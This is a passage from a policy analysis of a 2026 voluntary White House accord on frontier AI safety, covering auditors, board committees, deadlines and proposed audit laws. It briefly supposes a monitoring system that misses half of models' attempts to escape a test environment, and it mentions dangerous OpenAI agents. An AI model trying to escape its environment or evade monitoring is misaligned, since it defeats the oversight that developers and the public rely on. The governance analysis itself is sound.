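- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find

Unlike SB 53's public transparency reports, the accord covers models that no customer has used, because its controls apply during training. The accord also gives the board a defined job, which several companies' safety frameworks do not.

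Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies acknowledged that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei used the same words.

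Trump defended self-policing by arguing that AI models are complex and difficult for outsiders to get into. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a stronger version of this argument, warning that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists. But Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do the work under public supervision, not that companies should police themselves.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly welcomed the voluntary accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. He had been harsher in August about a different voluntary scheme, objecting in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that an AI testing framework that was both voluntary and unpublished wouldn't reassure anyone. The same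 objection could apply to audits under the accord if nobody publishes the results.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the whole approach. In remarks that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. An auditor can warn directors about a danger but has no way to raise the financial cost of ignoring it.

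### The December deadlines

On December 3, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By then xAI was taking part under the name of its parent company, SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines given in a White House statement.

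| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop anything |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
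| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The White House statement described the measures as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There are no clear penalties for missing a date, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. As of December 6, no completed audit under the accord had been reported, and none was due.

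Specific dates make the accord much easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, which Semafor also calls nonbinding. In February, analysts could ask each company for its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the date its board committee met. Companies would find it difficult to justify keeping any of these secret for security reasons.

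The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards in the meantime, but would then be checking its own advice. The board committee is also supposed to review compliance in January, when a newly hired auditor may have little to report. If so, the directors will depend mainly on the company's internal team. They could still use their first meeting to settle what the auditor may see and when it must finish.

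Six companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time, and there are few auditors to hire. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports panelists' view that the market for independent AI assurance hasn't yet developed at scale, partly because demand from companies has been too low. The accord creates some of that demand, but a company in a hurry may hire an evaluator it already works with.

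### Choosing the auditor and acting on the findings

The value of the accord's audits will depend largely on terms it doesn't settle. The table compares the accord with the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues.

| Question | Joint Commitment | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the auditor? | The company selects; no rule on payment | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor; disclosure of financial ties; research into other ways to pay |
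| What can the auditor see? | No stated minimum | Depending on the audit, model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews |
| Who sees the findings? | The board committee; no stated duty to publish | Boards and executives see the full report, regulators sometimes do, and the public gets a summary or redacted version |
| What follows a bad finding? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Customers, insurers and regulators can act on it as well |

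The company will presumably select and pay its own auditor, as companies do in ordinary financial audits. An honest audit is still possible, but the auditor's independence is most at risk when it depends on a few large clients, which Brundage and colleagues identify as a lesson of Enron and Wirecard. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist auditor could easily become this dependent. Waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers would help, as would a public body that could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation.

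The accord's term "auditor or evaluator" could include a firm that only tests models, which is a much smaller exercise than an audit. But the accord also requires the outsider to assess whether monitoring and controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

The choice of standard also determines which harms an auditor looks for. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A company could pass an audit based on those laws while its product caused these harms.

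The AI industry may write its own common standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Developers know the technology best and could probably agree on standards faster than Congress. But if they also choose the auditors and their own boards receive the findings, no outsider will control any stage of the process. Financial regulators deal with a similar problem by supervising the financial industry's self-regulatory bodies.

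Publication matters most when directors don't act. Suppose an auditor reports that a company's monitoring system misses half of its models' attempts to escape a test environment, and the board committee accepts management's promise to fix it next year. The company may have kept to the accord, which sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't require a pause in the meantime. Investors, customers and the government might object, but only if they knew. A company could publish the number of serious findings and how long each stayed open without revealing how to exploit them.

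### How independent a board committee can be

A board committee can't replace an outside auditor, because its members usually depend on management and the auditor for information. Its advantage is that it can order the delay of a model, if the board has given it that power, rather than just recommend one as an auditor would.

Reports of the accord's text don't include a definition of an "independent" committee. Stock exchanges generally ask whether a director has ties to the company or its management, but a director can pass that test and still owe the seat to a controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg can replace any director who serves on Meta's committee, and Elon Musk has similar control at SpaceX. Anthropic is in a better position because the two directors on its safety and risk committee hold seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls.

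OpenAI's obvious candidate for the January review is the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt releases and has formally requested two delays. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the commercial company's board. If OpenAI uses it, outsiders would learn more from a report on what the committee asked for and what management refused than from knowing that it met.

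### Proposals to make verification compulsory

California has twice come close to requiring audits. Lawfare notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits. Legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 the following year, even though the expert report behind that bill had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the passage, in which the experts cite the tobacco industry as proof that companies can distort public understanding.

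In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that support outside audits of AI but don't require them. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw this as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. The laws could also help a board choose a credible auditor.

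*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer, starts from a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may get hurt. To address this, the report recommends that public bodies verify what companies claim and that California strengthen the network of organisations that evaluate AI. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A company's models could then change so quickly that a yearly audit would be out of date long before the next one.

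Carnegie's question about how detailed safety frameworks should be also matters to auditors, who can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise if the promise is too vague. The Carnegie report's support for verification isn't entirely independent of Brundage and colleagues' case, because Michael Chen, Conrad Stosz and Dean Ball contributed to both projects.

OpenAI also wants compulsory checks. When Newsom signed the two laws, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally. The attack may have made the request more urgent, but in June OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had already called for public institutions able to evaluate frontier AI. It also said that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine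 the rules.

However, a "technical assessment" could mean only a test of a model. Such a test might have caught some of OpenAI's dangerous agents without examining the staff who saw the warnings or the directors who were supposed to oversee them. OpenAI could clarify the scope by asking Congress to include governance records and staff interviews.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would give a bad finding legal consequences. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, so developers couldn't pick a friendly tester.

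The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with bipartisan support, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. Illinois may therefore be the first American government to require yearly audits of a frontier developer, starting in January 2028.
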